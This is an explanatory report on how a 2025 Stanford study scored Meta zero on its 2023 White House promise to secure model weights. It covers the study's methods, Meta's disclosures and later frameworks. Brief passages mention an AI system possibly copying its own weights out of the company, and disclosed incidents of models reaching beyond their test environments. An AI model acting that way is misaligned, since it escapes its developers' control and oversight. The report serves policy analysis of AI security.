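# How Stanford's 2025 assessment scored Meta on the model-weight security commitment

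## What did Meta promise in July 2023 about protecting its model weights?

In July 2023 Meta, which develops the Llama AI models, joined six other American companies in making eight voluntary promises on AI to the White House. The third was to guard their model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, against outside thieves and their own staff. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues at Stanford, Brown and Harvard (2025), looked for public evidence that the companies had kept their promises. It gave Meta 0 points out of 3 on weight security. The score reflects what the researchers could find in Meta's public documents up to 31 December 2024, not how well Meta protects its weights. Nobody outside the company has been able to inspect that protection for the purpose of scoring it.

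### Model weights and what a copy is worth

An AI model's weights determine how it turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. Setting them through training takes enormous amounts of data and computing power. In its 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

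Someone who steals the finished weights skips all of that. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. The computing power costs an estimated less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of text, on average about three quarters of a word), and the thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves. The original developer can refuse requests and close accounts on its own servers, but it can't see or block how the stolen copy is used on someone else's.

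The law firm WilmerHale, in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), named rival companies and nation-states as the likely thieves. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by Ee and O'Brien, mentions warnings from the head of the National Security Agency and the US cyberspace ambassador that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cited concern a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

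Most of the companies that signed in July 2023 keep the weights of their best models private and let customers use the models through a website or an API (application programming interface), through which other software can send requests and get answers. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 post in which OpenAI said it shared the weights of its most capable models only with its partner Microsoft and gave everyone else access through an API.

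Meta, by contrast, let the public download Llama's weights, which makes Llama an open-weight model. The NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, describes the consequences of such a release. Anyone can adapt the model, for instance to a language it handles badly, with far less skill and money than it takes to train a new one. A hostile user can also train away the safeguards and share the altered model. Users can run the model on their own machines without sending data to the developer, which matters to a hospital or a bank, but the developer can no longer see or moderate what they do. The developer also can't take the weights back, because people who have downloaded them can keep sharing them after the original page disappears.

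In some respects, open and closed models differ only in degree. Users can also prompt closed models into ignoring their safeguards, and a developer can choose a middle option, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers. But RAND notes that once a model is public, securing particular copies of it no longer has any value.

### The companies that signed

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a fact sheet of 21 July, lists the first seven signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists those that joined on 12 September as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024,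 after launching its Apple Intelligence product.

Weight security is one of two promises under the heading of security; the other is to reward outsiders who report flaws. The remaining six include testing models before release, labelling AI-generated images, and using AI against problems like climate change. All eight are voluntary. The companies intended them to stay in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House presented them as a first step towards binding rules. President Biden's later executive order on AI has been rescinded, but Wang and colleagues point out that this did not undo the companies' promises.

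### The commitment, clause by clause

Meta agreed to the commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The heading of the third calls on companies to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insider threats, so as to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights". A company can invest in safeguards and still have poor ones, but the three sentences under the heading are firmer and contain four duties.

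The first duty is to treat unreleased weights "as core intellectual property for their business", especially with regard to cybersecurity and insider threats. In practice, a company should protect the weights as it already protects its most closely held source code or designs. How much a company has promised therefore depends on how carefully it guards its trade secrets. This standard is based on what the weights are worth to their owner, whereas RAND argues that the theft of a sufficiently capable model could also harm the public. The White House also did not define "unreleased", so weights that a company has shared with selected researchers, but not with the public, could plausibly count as either released or unreleased.

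Meta also promised "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". A company would have to work out who needs the weights, remove everyone else's permissions and log who uses them. But the company decides what each job requires, and the text sets no maximum number of people. Security specialists also disagree about the number. Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights cannot be secure unless far fewer people have access, for example in the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND's own suggestion would partly address this disagreement. Most work with a model does not require reading the full weights, so staff can use a restricted software interface that makes copying difficult. The clause also does not mention partners and cloud providers, whose employees may be able to reach the weights without working for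 the signatory.

The third duty is to establish "a robust insider threat detection program", though the commitment doesn't define "robust". An insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access will steal, leak or damage what they can reach. Access limits reduce the number of people who could do this, and a detection program is meant to catch those who still have access and misuse it. It might involve watching for unusual activity around the weights and giving staff a way to report suspicious behaviour. The program must be consistent with how the company protects its "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets", so the standard is again internal to the company.

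RAND's study gives some sense of how demanding this duty could be. It sets out five levels of security for weights:

| Level | Attackers that the security should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

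Insider threat programs first appear at RAND's level 3, and RAND warns that insiders are still among the biggest risks at level 2. So a company that takes this clause seriously is aiming beyond ordinary good practice, at least on this point. But RAND published the levels in 2024, after Meta had signed, as guidance for security teams, and the White House text does not include them. Having an insider threat program also does not by itself put a company at level 3, which requires dozens of other measures.

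Finally, the companies must keep the weights in an "appropriately secure environment", which is meant to make an "unsanctioned release" less likely. The duty covers both "storing and working with" them, so it also applies to copies on researchers' laptops. Weights suit this sort of control because they are very large files, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice, and because a company can keep them on a few secured servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with the know-how behind a model, which is scattered across documents, conversations and people's heads.

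The meaning of "appropriately" depends on which attackers a company wants to stop. At RAND's security level 2, the weights are stored on servers in guarded data centres and encrypted whenever they are moved, and the company tracks every copy. Level 3 adds central storage on dedicated devices, with narrow interfaces for users. At level 5, which RAND considered out of reach in 2024, the weights are on a network cut off from the outside world except when the model is in production use. A company could describe its environment as appropriate at almost any point on this scale.

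### The models in scope

These duties apply only to weights "for models in scope". Where the July promises mention particular models, they cover only "generative models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House listed OpenAI's GPT-4 and image generator DALL-E 2, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan as examples of that frontier, but no Meta model.

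The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), took this to mean that the promises applied only to the next generation of models. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed to the same limit three days after the announcement. If they are right, the weight-security commitment did not cover GPT-4, even though its weights were secret and presumably worth stealing.

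The word "current" is also ambiguous. If it refers to July 2023, the threshold stays at the level of GPT-4 and its rivals that summer, and more models exceed it over time. If it refers to a moving frontier, the clause applies to a company only once it has a model better than everything already on the market, so a company that was always slightly behind would never have to comply. "Overall more powerful" is just as hard to apply, because the White House specified neither a test nor an amount of computing power. Whether Llama is covered may depend on which reading one adopts.

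The September version, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, repeats the weight-security clauses word for word but applies them to models that surpass the best one the signing company has produced. This is a much wider promise for a company behind the frontier, because it covers the company's new best model even if competitors have had better ones for a year. The September version also has a preamble that ties the handling of risk to each system's capabilities, which gives a company with a modest model some room to do less. The White House announced the second round as a commitment by the eight new companies. Meta had signed in July, so the July wording is the safer basis for judging what it promised.

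### Permission to release, and no duty to report

The commitment does not prevent a company from publishing its weights. The clause on secure storage concerns "unsanctioned" release, which implies that a company may sanction one. The July fact sheet is more explicit, since it records the companies' agreement that weights should be "released only when intended and when security risks are considered". A leak would clearly fail that standard, but a deliberate publication after some kind of risk review would seem to meet it. The White House did not specify how thorough the review should be or what finding should stop a release. Ee and O'Brien considered this one of the most notable omissions in the announcement, but were not surprised by it because Meta and most of the other signatories differed so much on publishing models. Tim Fist of CNAS argued for going further, with guardrails on developers'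 freedom to widely distribute models that could threaten national security.

The promises also did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account, as the Associated Press noted the same day in *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow...* (2023). Davis Wright Tremaine found no enforcement or compliance mechanism either, but saw one possible legal risk because the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices and has in the past treated broken public promises as such. To use that power here, the commission would presumably need evidence of what happened inside a company's security department.

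In September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that was meant to fill part of this gap. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it provides for internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is also voluntary, and it came too late to provide evidence for the 2025 study.

The sixth of the 2023 commitments requires companies to report publicly on the capabilities and limitations of major new models, and the first adds the companies' testing and safety procedures to those reports. The weight-security commitment has no such requirement, so Meta could have carried out all four of its duties without publishing anything about them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but each of their three yes-or-no tests for the commitment required public evidence.

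## How did the 2025 study arrive at zero for Meta?

Jennifer Wang at Brown, Kayla Huang at Harvard, and Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani at Stanford published the assessment in October 2025 in the proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. They modelled their method on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a 2023 project that Klyman and Bommasani had also worked on, which scores AI developers on how much they disclose. In the 2025 study, they scored companies on whether they had kept their promises, but still gave credit only for what the companies had disclosed.

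### From promises to points

The White House had not specified what would count as keeping any of the eight promises, so Wang and colleagues divided the text into 30 indicators they could score. Each indicator is a yes-or-no test based on an excerpt from the commitments and is worth one point. Each promise has between two and seven indicators. Scoring 16 companies on all 30 indicators produced 480 scores.

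A company got 1 on an indicator if the researchers found public documents that sufficiently showed it had done what the indicator required. It got 0 if they found nothing relevant or considered what they found insufficient. They found a relevant document on Meta's weight security, so those zeros reflect a judgement about the document's content.

The researchers accepted only material that a company had published itself. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses, partly for fairness, since each company could then control its score through what it published. A company could therefore also raise its score just by describing what it already did, without improving its security. A company could keep the weight-security promise without publishing anything, but Wang and colleagues thought it fair to rely on public documents because the promises were so prominent and the companies had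 spoken in favour of transparency.

The researchers first collected each company's main documents, such as blog posts, technical reports, safety policies and model cards (the fact sheets that developers publish with a model). They then used a standard question to ask Perplexity, an AI search engine, what each company had done since the beginning of 2023 that might fit each indicator. They checked the pages that Perplexity returned and added the relevant ones to what they had found by hand.

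They reviewed hundreds of documents this way but did not consider the collection complete, since companies take pages down or place them several layers deep on their websites. Missing a document could lower a company's score but was unlikely to raise it, so gaps in the search would tend to make scores too low.

Two of the four authors then scored all 480 pairs independently, backing each score with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 pairs, or 75.6%. All four authors discussed the other 117 and settled on a final score. The paper describes 75.6% as substantial agreement, which seems a little generous for yes-or-no scores. Companies earned roughly half of the available points, so two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree about half the time.

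Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreements mainly to the vague wording of the commitments and to differences in how much detail companies publish. They also developed their detailed criteria while scoring, partly in response to these disagreements. The paper reports agreement only for all 480 scores together, so it isn't clear whether the two scorers initially agreed about Meta's weight security.

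For indicators that concern a particular model, the researchers scored one flagship model or system per company, as of 31 December 2024. They chose the one they considered most prominent or capable, based on the company's own public description. For Meta this was Llama 3.3, whose weights anyone could already download. The researchers acknowledge that the companies' promises may cover other models too.

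### The three tests for weight security

The weight-security commitment contains four duties, but the researchers turned only three into indicators. The duty to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property has no indicator of its own. The table shows what each indicator required and why Meta did not score a point for it.

| Indicator | What the company's documents had to show | Reason given for Meta's 0 |
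|---|---|---|
| Model weight cybersecurity practices | Security controls that specifically protect the weights. General good practice in cloud security or cybersecurity does not count. | Meta does not specifically indicate that it has such practices for its Llama models. |
| Insider threat detection program | An insider threat detection program that relates to the company's models or AI services. | Meta indicates an intention to implement insider threat detection but provides no evidence that it has done so. |
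| Limiting weight-level access to relevant personnel | Access to the weights only for authorised staff whose role requires it. Limits on access to data or code do not count. | The same sentence as for insider threat detection. |

In some respects, these criteria are easier to meet than Meta's promise. Meta promised a "robust" insider threat program, but the indicator requires only that a program exist. The criteria also don't set a minimum level of protection, such as one of RAND's five security levels.

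The scoring rules require evidence that is specifically about a company's models. Meta might protect its weights through the same security operation that protects its other assets. But if it had published a detailed account of that operation without mentioning its models, it would still have scored 0 on the first indicator.

The researchers cite a single source for all three zeros, an overview of its AI safety policies that Meta prepared for the UK's AI Safety Summit. The overview dates from October 2023, about three months after Meta made the promise and 14 months before the study's cut-off. It also predates Llama 3.3, the model on which the researchers scored Meta. A statement of intention is roughly what one would expect three months after a promise. It is a bigger problem for Meta that the researchers cite nothing later to show that it followed through.

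The reason given for the third zero concerns insider threat detection and does not mention access to weights. Someone probably copied the sentence from the row above by mistake, and the error survived a revision of the paper. The researchers may have judged Meta's position on access, like its position on insiders, to be an intention without proof, and then entered the wrong sentence. Or they may never have assessed access separately. The score may well be correct, but readers can check the reasoning only for the other two zeros.

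### How other companies earned their points

Weight security was the only one of the eight promises on which Meta scored zero. Overall, Meta earned 20 of 30 points, or 66.7%, tying Amazon and trailing only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The average score was between 52% and 54%, depending on the version of the paper.

Meta got all four points for helping people identify AI-generated content and five of seven for public reporting. The reporting points came from the Llama 3.3 model card, where Meta describes the model's capabilities, limitations, intended and prohibited uses, and safety tests. Meta published a fair amount about its flagship model, but the researchers accepted none of it as evidence of how the company guards weights.

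The six highest-scoring companies were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association concerned with the safety of advanced AI. Meta was the only one of them without a point for weight security:

| Company | Cybersecurity for weights | Insider threat program | Access limits | Total out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Microsoft | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
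| OpenAI | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Amazon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Google | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI's point for access has the most specific evidence. The company had described AccessManager, an internal service that controls who can reach sensitive resources, and explicitly listed model weights among them. The researchers also credited both OpenAI and Microsoft with a secure research environment dedicated to model security.

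The most useful comparison for Meta is Microsoft, whose two points rest on an update it prepared for the same UK summit, so a policy statement written for that summit could earn points. According to Wang and colleagues, Microsoft described security controls specific to its models, restrictions on access to its AI technology, and logs of access requests that help it spot unauthorised ones. The researchers read these as measures already in place, whereas they read Meta's document as a statement of what it intended to do.

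Anthropic earned the only point that any company received for an insider threat program, because it had indicated as part of its security standard that it had one. The researchers didn't inspect the program, and their criterion didn't require them to assess how well it worked. Anthropic scored higher than Meta on this indicator because it had stated that a program existed, whereas Meta had only announced that it intended to have one. This difference matters for holding the companies to their word, since a false statement about an existing program would be more serious than a delayed plan. But it is weak evidence about which company's weights are safer from its own staff.

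OpenAI got 0 for insider threats. The source listed beside that score is a 2024 article by Rafieyan, "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees". If the article is accurate, OpenAI was building at least some capacity to deal with such threats, but under the study's rules it could not get the point on the basis of an outside article.

Google's point is harder to reconcile with the criteria. The stated reason is that Google limits access to personnel who need it for business purposes, with no mention of weights, and the source appears to be a general description of how Google protects its production services. Cohere had similarly said that only authorised employees whose role required it could access its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools. The researchers gave Cohere 0 because securing access to infrastructure is not the same as securing access to weights. Google's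 document may be more specific than the one-line summary, but going by the stated reasons, the researchers seem to have treated two similar disclosures differently. With only three points available, one such decision changes a company's score by a third of the scale.

Other companies also scored 0 out of 3, for reasons ranging from no relevant disclosure to disclosures that narrowly missed the criteria. IBM and Nvidia offer related security services to customers but did not clearly disclose using them for their own models. Inflection restricted access to its data and code, but the criteria don't count those protections. The researchers found no relevant evidence for Stability AI on any of the three indicators.

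Companies may be withholding some of this information deliberately. Wang and colleagues accept that fully disclosing how a company secures its weights could make the weights less secure, and that companies may not be free to reveal what they have shared with governments or each other. But at least one company met each of the three indicators, so Wang and colleagues argue that the others could probably disclose more without putting their weights at risk.

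This is convincing for disclosures as modest as the ones that earned points, since a thief learns very little from confirmation that a large AI company watches for insider threats. It is less convincing for details that would let outsiders judge how good the protection is, such as which systems hold the weights or what triggers an alert, but the study's criteria did not require those. Meta could probably have earned at least the insider-threat point with a sentence confirming that its program was running.

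### Why the study has two averages

Wang and colleagues give two averages for weight security, 17% and 22.9%. The averages differ because of how the team scored Palantir, a data analytics company.

The 16 companies could earn three points each on this promise, or 48 in total. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Google earned 8 between them, for an average score of 16.7%. An earlier version of the full paper gives this average and shows 11 companies with zero, including Palantir.

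In the revised version of September 2025, the researchers gave Palantir all three points by default because, to their knowledge, it does not develop frontier models. Palantir had not published any evidence that met the criteria. Those points raise the total to 11/48, or 22.9%, and leave ten companies with zero.

Wang and colleagues did not carry the change through the whole paper. In the revised version, the abstract still has 17% and eleven zeros. The results section has 22.9% but still has eleven zeros, while the table of scores shows ten. Palantir's overall result is 36.7% (11 of 30 points) in the text but 47% (14 of 30) in the chart. In the shorter conference version, they also keep the 17% and name Palantir among the eleven companies with zero.

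The researchers also gave default points for the promise to mark audio and images as AI-generated. Companies whose flagship models don't generate such content got the points automatically, which helps explain why the average for that promise was 92%. This avoids penalising companies for not doing something irrelevant to their business. But it also inflates the average, so more companies appear to have documented their practices than actually did.

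Leaving Palantir out of the weight-security calculation would avoid the problem. The other 15 companies earned 8 of 45 points, or 17.8%, so the older figure of 17% better reflects how much the signatories had published. The researchers also don't seem to have applied the exemption evenly. They scored Scale AI on Donovan, a product for military and intelligence planning, rather than on a foundation model of its own, yet its score stayed at zero.

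Meta scored 0 out of 3 in every version. It trains its own models, and the researchers gave it no default points for weight security even though it publishes the weights of its flagship model.

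## What has Meta itself said about securing its weights?

All three of Meta's zeros go back to one document, which it wrote for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The UK government said in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) that it had asked leading AI companies to outline their policies in nine areas, including security controls, which covered the security of model weights. It listed the same seven companies that had signed the White House commitments in July, and hoped that publishing their answers would show how they were putting such commitments into practice. So Meta had been asked directly about securing model weights, and a description of what it already did would have been a natural reply.

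### The October 2023 submission

Meta (2023) covered weight security in about 260 words, beginning with its current practices. It said it trains and evaluates models ranging from open research on public data to proprietary models for consumer products, and matches the security of its computing environments to the sensitivity of each project. It said it actively manages and physically secures these environments, which "are supported by a variety of insider threat detection programs" that vary with the risk of the work.

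Meta then addressed the White House promise in the future tense. It said that, for the unreleased weights of frontier systems, it "will limit access" to people whose jobs require it and "will have in place" a robust insider threat detection program. It also said it would work with those weights in an appropriately secure environment. Nearly all of this wording comes from the White House text, including the comparison with the company's most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets. Meta left out that text's reference to storing the weights, possibly by accident when paraphrasing, and added no detail about how it would carry out the promise.

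Other parts of the submission are much more concrete. Meta described the risks it had tested Llama 2 for, the kinds of attack it had tried, and its part in a public exercise at the DEFCON hacking convention, where more than 2,500 hackers tested models from several companies. Some of this difference is understandable, because details about a security system are more useful to a thief than details about a safety test. But Meta could have said that it already limits access, rather than that it will, without helping a thief.

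### Do the three zeros fit the text?

Meta scored zero for cybersecurity. Its statements about managed and physically secure environments apply to its AI work in general, and Wang and colleagues did not count general good practice. Meta described no controls that specifically protect weights.

The zero for access limits also fits the submission, which provides the reason missing from the study. Meta wrote only that it will limit access. This repeats what it had promised the White House three months earlier and isn't evidence that it has kept that promise.

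The score of zero on insider threats is harder to defend. The researchers read the document as a statement of intention, which is fair for the passage on frontier weights. But their explanation doesn't mention the earlier sentence in which Meta said that insider threat programs already supported the environments where it trains its models.

There are still reasons to give no point for that sentence, which has no detail or proof behind it. Programs "corresponding to the level of risk" could mean close monitoring of a proprietary model and almost none of an open research project, and Meta did not say where Llama fell. If the existing programs already protected frontier weights as well as the White House promise required, Meta also had little reason to write that it will have a robust one in place. A sceptical reader could conclude that the existing programs were ordinary corporate security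 and that the robust one was still to come.

The future tense has a more innocent explanation, though. Meta restricted that passage to frontier systems "as defined in the White House Commitments", and in October 2023 it may not have had a model powerful enough to qualify. In that case, it could only make promises about future models, whatever programs it was already running. Meta also wrote that the commitments reflected things it had been building into its products for years, but that is too general to tell us much about weight security.

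The study required only that a program exist and relate to the company's models or AI services. Meta's sentence is about environments for training and evaluating AI models, so it seems to meet both conditions. Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic the point for indicating that it had a program, and there is no obvious reason to hold Meta to a higher standard. The age of Meta's statement shouldn't disqualify it either, since Microsoft earned its two points with a document for the same summit.

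On the study's own criteria, the case for giving Meta a point for insider threats looks stronger than the case for a zero. The point would raise Meta to 1 of 3 on weight security (33%) and from 20 to 21 of 30 overall (70%). Meta would overtake Amazon overall and tie with Amazon and Google on weight security, and Anthropic would no longer be the only company with a point for insider threats. The average for weight security, excluding Palantir, would rise from 17.8% to 20%. But the point would rest on a single unsupported sentence from 2023, so it would add very little to what outsiders know about Meta's security.

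### Rules for future models

Meta published its next major statement, its first Frontier AI Framework, on 3 February 2025, about five weeks after the study's cut-off. It did so in line with another set of voluntary promises it had signed in May 2024. Under the framework, Meta assesses how much a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, for example with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and assigns the model a risk level. That level determines how Meta protects the model and whether the company can release it.

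The table compares version 1.1 of Meta's framework (Meta, 2025) with its successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* of April 2026. Exfiltration means copying the weights out of the company's systems.

| Risk level | Version 1.1 (2025) | Version 2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Only a small number of experts have access. Meta protects against hacking or exfiltration as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. | Meta starts protocols for heightened access controls on the weights, overseen by senior managers, to prevent tampering or exfiltration. The same qualification applies. |
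| High | Only a core research team has access. Meta protects against hacking or exfiltration. | Meta starts protocols for heightened access controls on the weights and protects against tampering or exfiltration. |
| Moderate (version 2: moderate or lower) | Security depends on how Meta plans to release the model. | Security depends on how Meta plans to deploy the model. |

Version 1.1 sets fairly clear limits on access, but only for models that Meta has placed at the high or critical level. It therefore doesn't show how Meta was protecting any model it had at the time. It covers forthcoming models at least as capable as the most advanced existing ones, so it leaves out Llama 3.3, which was already public. The security rules don't mention insiders, although restricting access to a small team reduces the number of people who could leak the weights.

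In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta described version 2 as more rigorous, but version 2 is less specific about access to weights. "Heightened access controls" could mean almost any tightening of Meta's normal access, and the new rules for high-risk models don't put any other limit in place of the core research team. For critical-risk models, Meta still refers to "strictly scoping down access to model weights". It acknowledges that this is incompatible with active development, which needs a broader team, and it would continue development only once safeguards had reduced the risk.

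Both versions also limit the protection of critical-risk models to what is feasible and commercially practicable, but they don't set that limit for high-risk models. On paper, this gives Meta the most leeway with the models whose theft would be most dangerous.

Version 2 is stronger on insider threats. Meta wrote that it maintains processes to ensure that its weight security meets a baseline of controls against exfiltration or tampering "by internal and external threat actors". This describes current practice and applies to every frontier model Meta releases under the framework, whatever its risk level. But Meta did not list the baseline controls, so outsiders can't judge how demanding they are.

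The framework also defines a frontier model broadly. A new model can qualify if Meta expects it to be more capable than the company's existing models in one of the dangerous areas, or if its training took at least 10^26 computing operations. Meta can therefore have a frontier model without leading the industry, whereas it was doubtful that it could under the July 2023 promise. Here the framework is closer to the wording that the White House agreed with the eight companies that joined in September 2023.

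Meta also raised the possibility that an AI system might exploit a security flaw to copy its own weights out of the company, a threat the 2023 commitment did not mention. It listed this among possible dangers that need more research before Meta can assess them rigorously.

Meta promised to publish a safety report for each frontier release, which is the most useful change for anyone trying to score it from public documents. Each report is to include an overview of Meta's approach to weight security and its practices against external or internal threats, though Meta can redact trade secrets. If Meta had published such an overview by the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues would have had something newer to score than the summit submission. Meta is also developing a procedure for employees to confidentially report breaches of the framework, which could help with rules that outsiders can't check.

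### The 2026 safety reports

Meta first gave a detailed account of how it protects weights in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta did not release Muse Spark as an open-weight model. The account is in the present tense throughout.

Meta keeps a central inventory of where its weights are and how it has classified them, from the start of a model's life until after release. It also looks for unregistered copies. Meta scores the sensitivity of each checkpoint, a version of the weights saved during training, and applies stricter controls to checkpoints with higher scores. It restricts access to read or change the weights. It also monitors centrally and continuously for unauthorised access, tampering or theft, and has tools to investigate and contain incidents. Meta studies potential attackers and uses what it learns to improve its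 defences.

Wang and colleagues found no such statement from Meta. Meta's statement would probably have met their cybersecurity criterion, since it describes controls that specifically protect weights. Whether it would have met the access criterion is less certain, because Meta wrote that it limits access but not that only staff who need the weights can reach them.

It's even less clear that the report would have earned the insider threat point. The security section does not contain the word "insider", and Meta did not separate its practices against internal threats from those against external ones. Monitoring for theft would presumably catch some employees, but someone with legitimate access might do damage without triggering an alert for unauthorised access. Oddly, Meta mentioned insider threat programs in 2023, when it had little else to report, but not in a much fuller description two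 and a half years later.

The description is also hard to compare with an outside standard. RAND's security level 2 includes tracking every copy of the weights, and Meta's inventory seems to have the same purpose. But Meta did not say in the security section where it stores the weights, how many people can read them, whether it encrypts them or whether anyone outside has tested its defences. So the report is decent evidence that Meta has a system for protecting weights, but much weaker evidence about which attackers that system could stop.

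By Meta's own assessment, a theft of Muse Spark's weights could have serious consequences. Meta could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would substantially help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack, so it placed the model at the high risk level. Meta then reduced the risk with safeguards such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests. It did not test the effects of malicious retraining because it assumed that users would have no access to the weights. A thief would have that access and could retrain the model to stop refusing.

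The framework calls for heightened access controls for a high-risk model. In the security section, Meta described its approach to all its models but did not say which controls it had applied to Muse Spark.

Meta said even less about security in July 2026, when it released Muse Spark 1.1 and let outside developers use it through an API. The new version was considerably better at hacking. Its success rate on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges, was 92.9%, up from 65.4% for the first version, and Meta could no longer rule out that the model was high-risk in cybersecurity too. But the security section of Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) is only two sentences long. It refers readers to the April report and confirms that the same approach still applies. Readers can't tell from this whether Meta strengthened its controls in the meantime.

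### The 2026 accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, together with leaders of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. According to Mascellino, the accord has four layers:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
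- an internal team that checks those controls
- an outside auditor that assesses whether they work
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the whole arrangement

Mascellino's account of these layers does not mention weight security or insider threats. The closest provision is that companies should ensure their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. This provision mainly covers harm a model might do to other systems, while the 2023 promise was about what people might do with the model's weights. The two would overlap if a model copied its own weights out of the company, but controls on a model's behaviour would not stop an employee from copying them.

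The companies have since agreed on deadlines, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. None of these five commitments refers to weights. It seems to be up to Meta whether to include weight protection among its technical safety controls. If it did, the auditor would presumably examine it.

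At the signing of the accord, Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but the companies have not set a deadline for the auditors. None of the five commitments requires Meta to publish its auditor's findings, so even a thorough audit of its weight security could give outsiders no new information to score.

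## Does the promise bind a company that publishes its weights?

The promise binds Meta to protect a model's weights until it chooses to publish them. Meta had several models, so whether it had anything to protect has to be judged for each one. It had nothing to protect for Llama 3.3, the model on which the 2025 study scored it, at the cut-off on 31 December 2024.

### Published, pending and withheld weights

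Meta published Llama 3.3's weights in early December 2024, about three and a half weeks before the cut-off. From then on, anyone who accepted the licence could download them, so Meta could no longer limit access to people whose jobs required it, and there was no point in watching for someone who might leak them. The duty to treat weights as core intellectual property also refers only to unreleased ones. This is true even if the published weights still count as "proprietary" because Meta owns them and its licence prohibits a range of harmful uses.

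Until that release, Llama 3.3's weights were as secret as any other unreleased model's. If the model was powerful enough to be in scope, the promise applied throughout training and testing, even if Meta had always planned to publish it. During this period, a developer looks for dangerous abilities, adds safeguards, and may still decide not to publish. A thief who copies the weights takes that decision away. Theft matters less as the release date approaches, because someone who steals the finished model the night before launch gets it only a few hours early.

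If Meta never publishes a model's weights, no release ends its duty to secure them. Meta had such models even when it was best known for openness. In comments to the NTIA in March 2024, Meta wrote that it had released only a demo and a research paper for Audiobox, an audio generator, and had let a small group of researchers use the model itself, because it worried that people would use it to imitate voices. It also held back a model that decodes images from brain activity. Both are specialised systems, so they may well fall outside a promise about models "overall more powerful" than the frontier, but Meta was still relying on keeping some weights out of circulation.

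### Was Llama 3.3 powerful enough to be covered?

Llama 3.3 was a poor fit for most readings of the promise's scope. The July wording, which Meta signed, defines that scope relative to the industry frontier, and the September wording defines it relative to the company's own best model. Meta presented Llama 3.3 as a smaller, cheaper model that performed about as well as its largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024.

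Llama 3.1 405B was close to the frontier when it was released. *Llama 3.1-405B*, a page in the research group Epoch AI's database of AI models, ranks it second of the 67 models tracked at the time. The model scores 128 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, level with OpenAI's GPT-4o and two points behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had come out a month earlier.

| Reading of the scope | Llama 3.1 405B before release | Llama 3.3 before release |
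|---|---|---|
| July wording, frontier fixed in summer 2023 | Very likely covered | Probably covered |
| July wording, frontier moves over time | Probably not covered, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet was ahead | Not covered |
| September wording, company's own best model | Covered | Doubtful, since it roughly matched Llama 3.1 405B |

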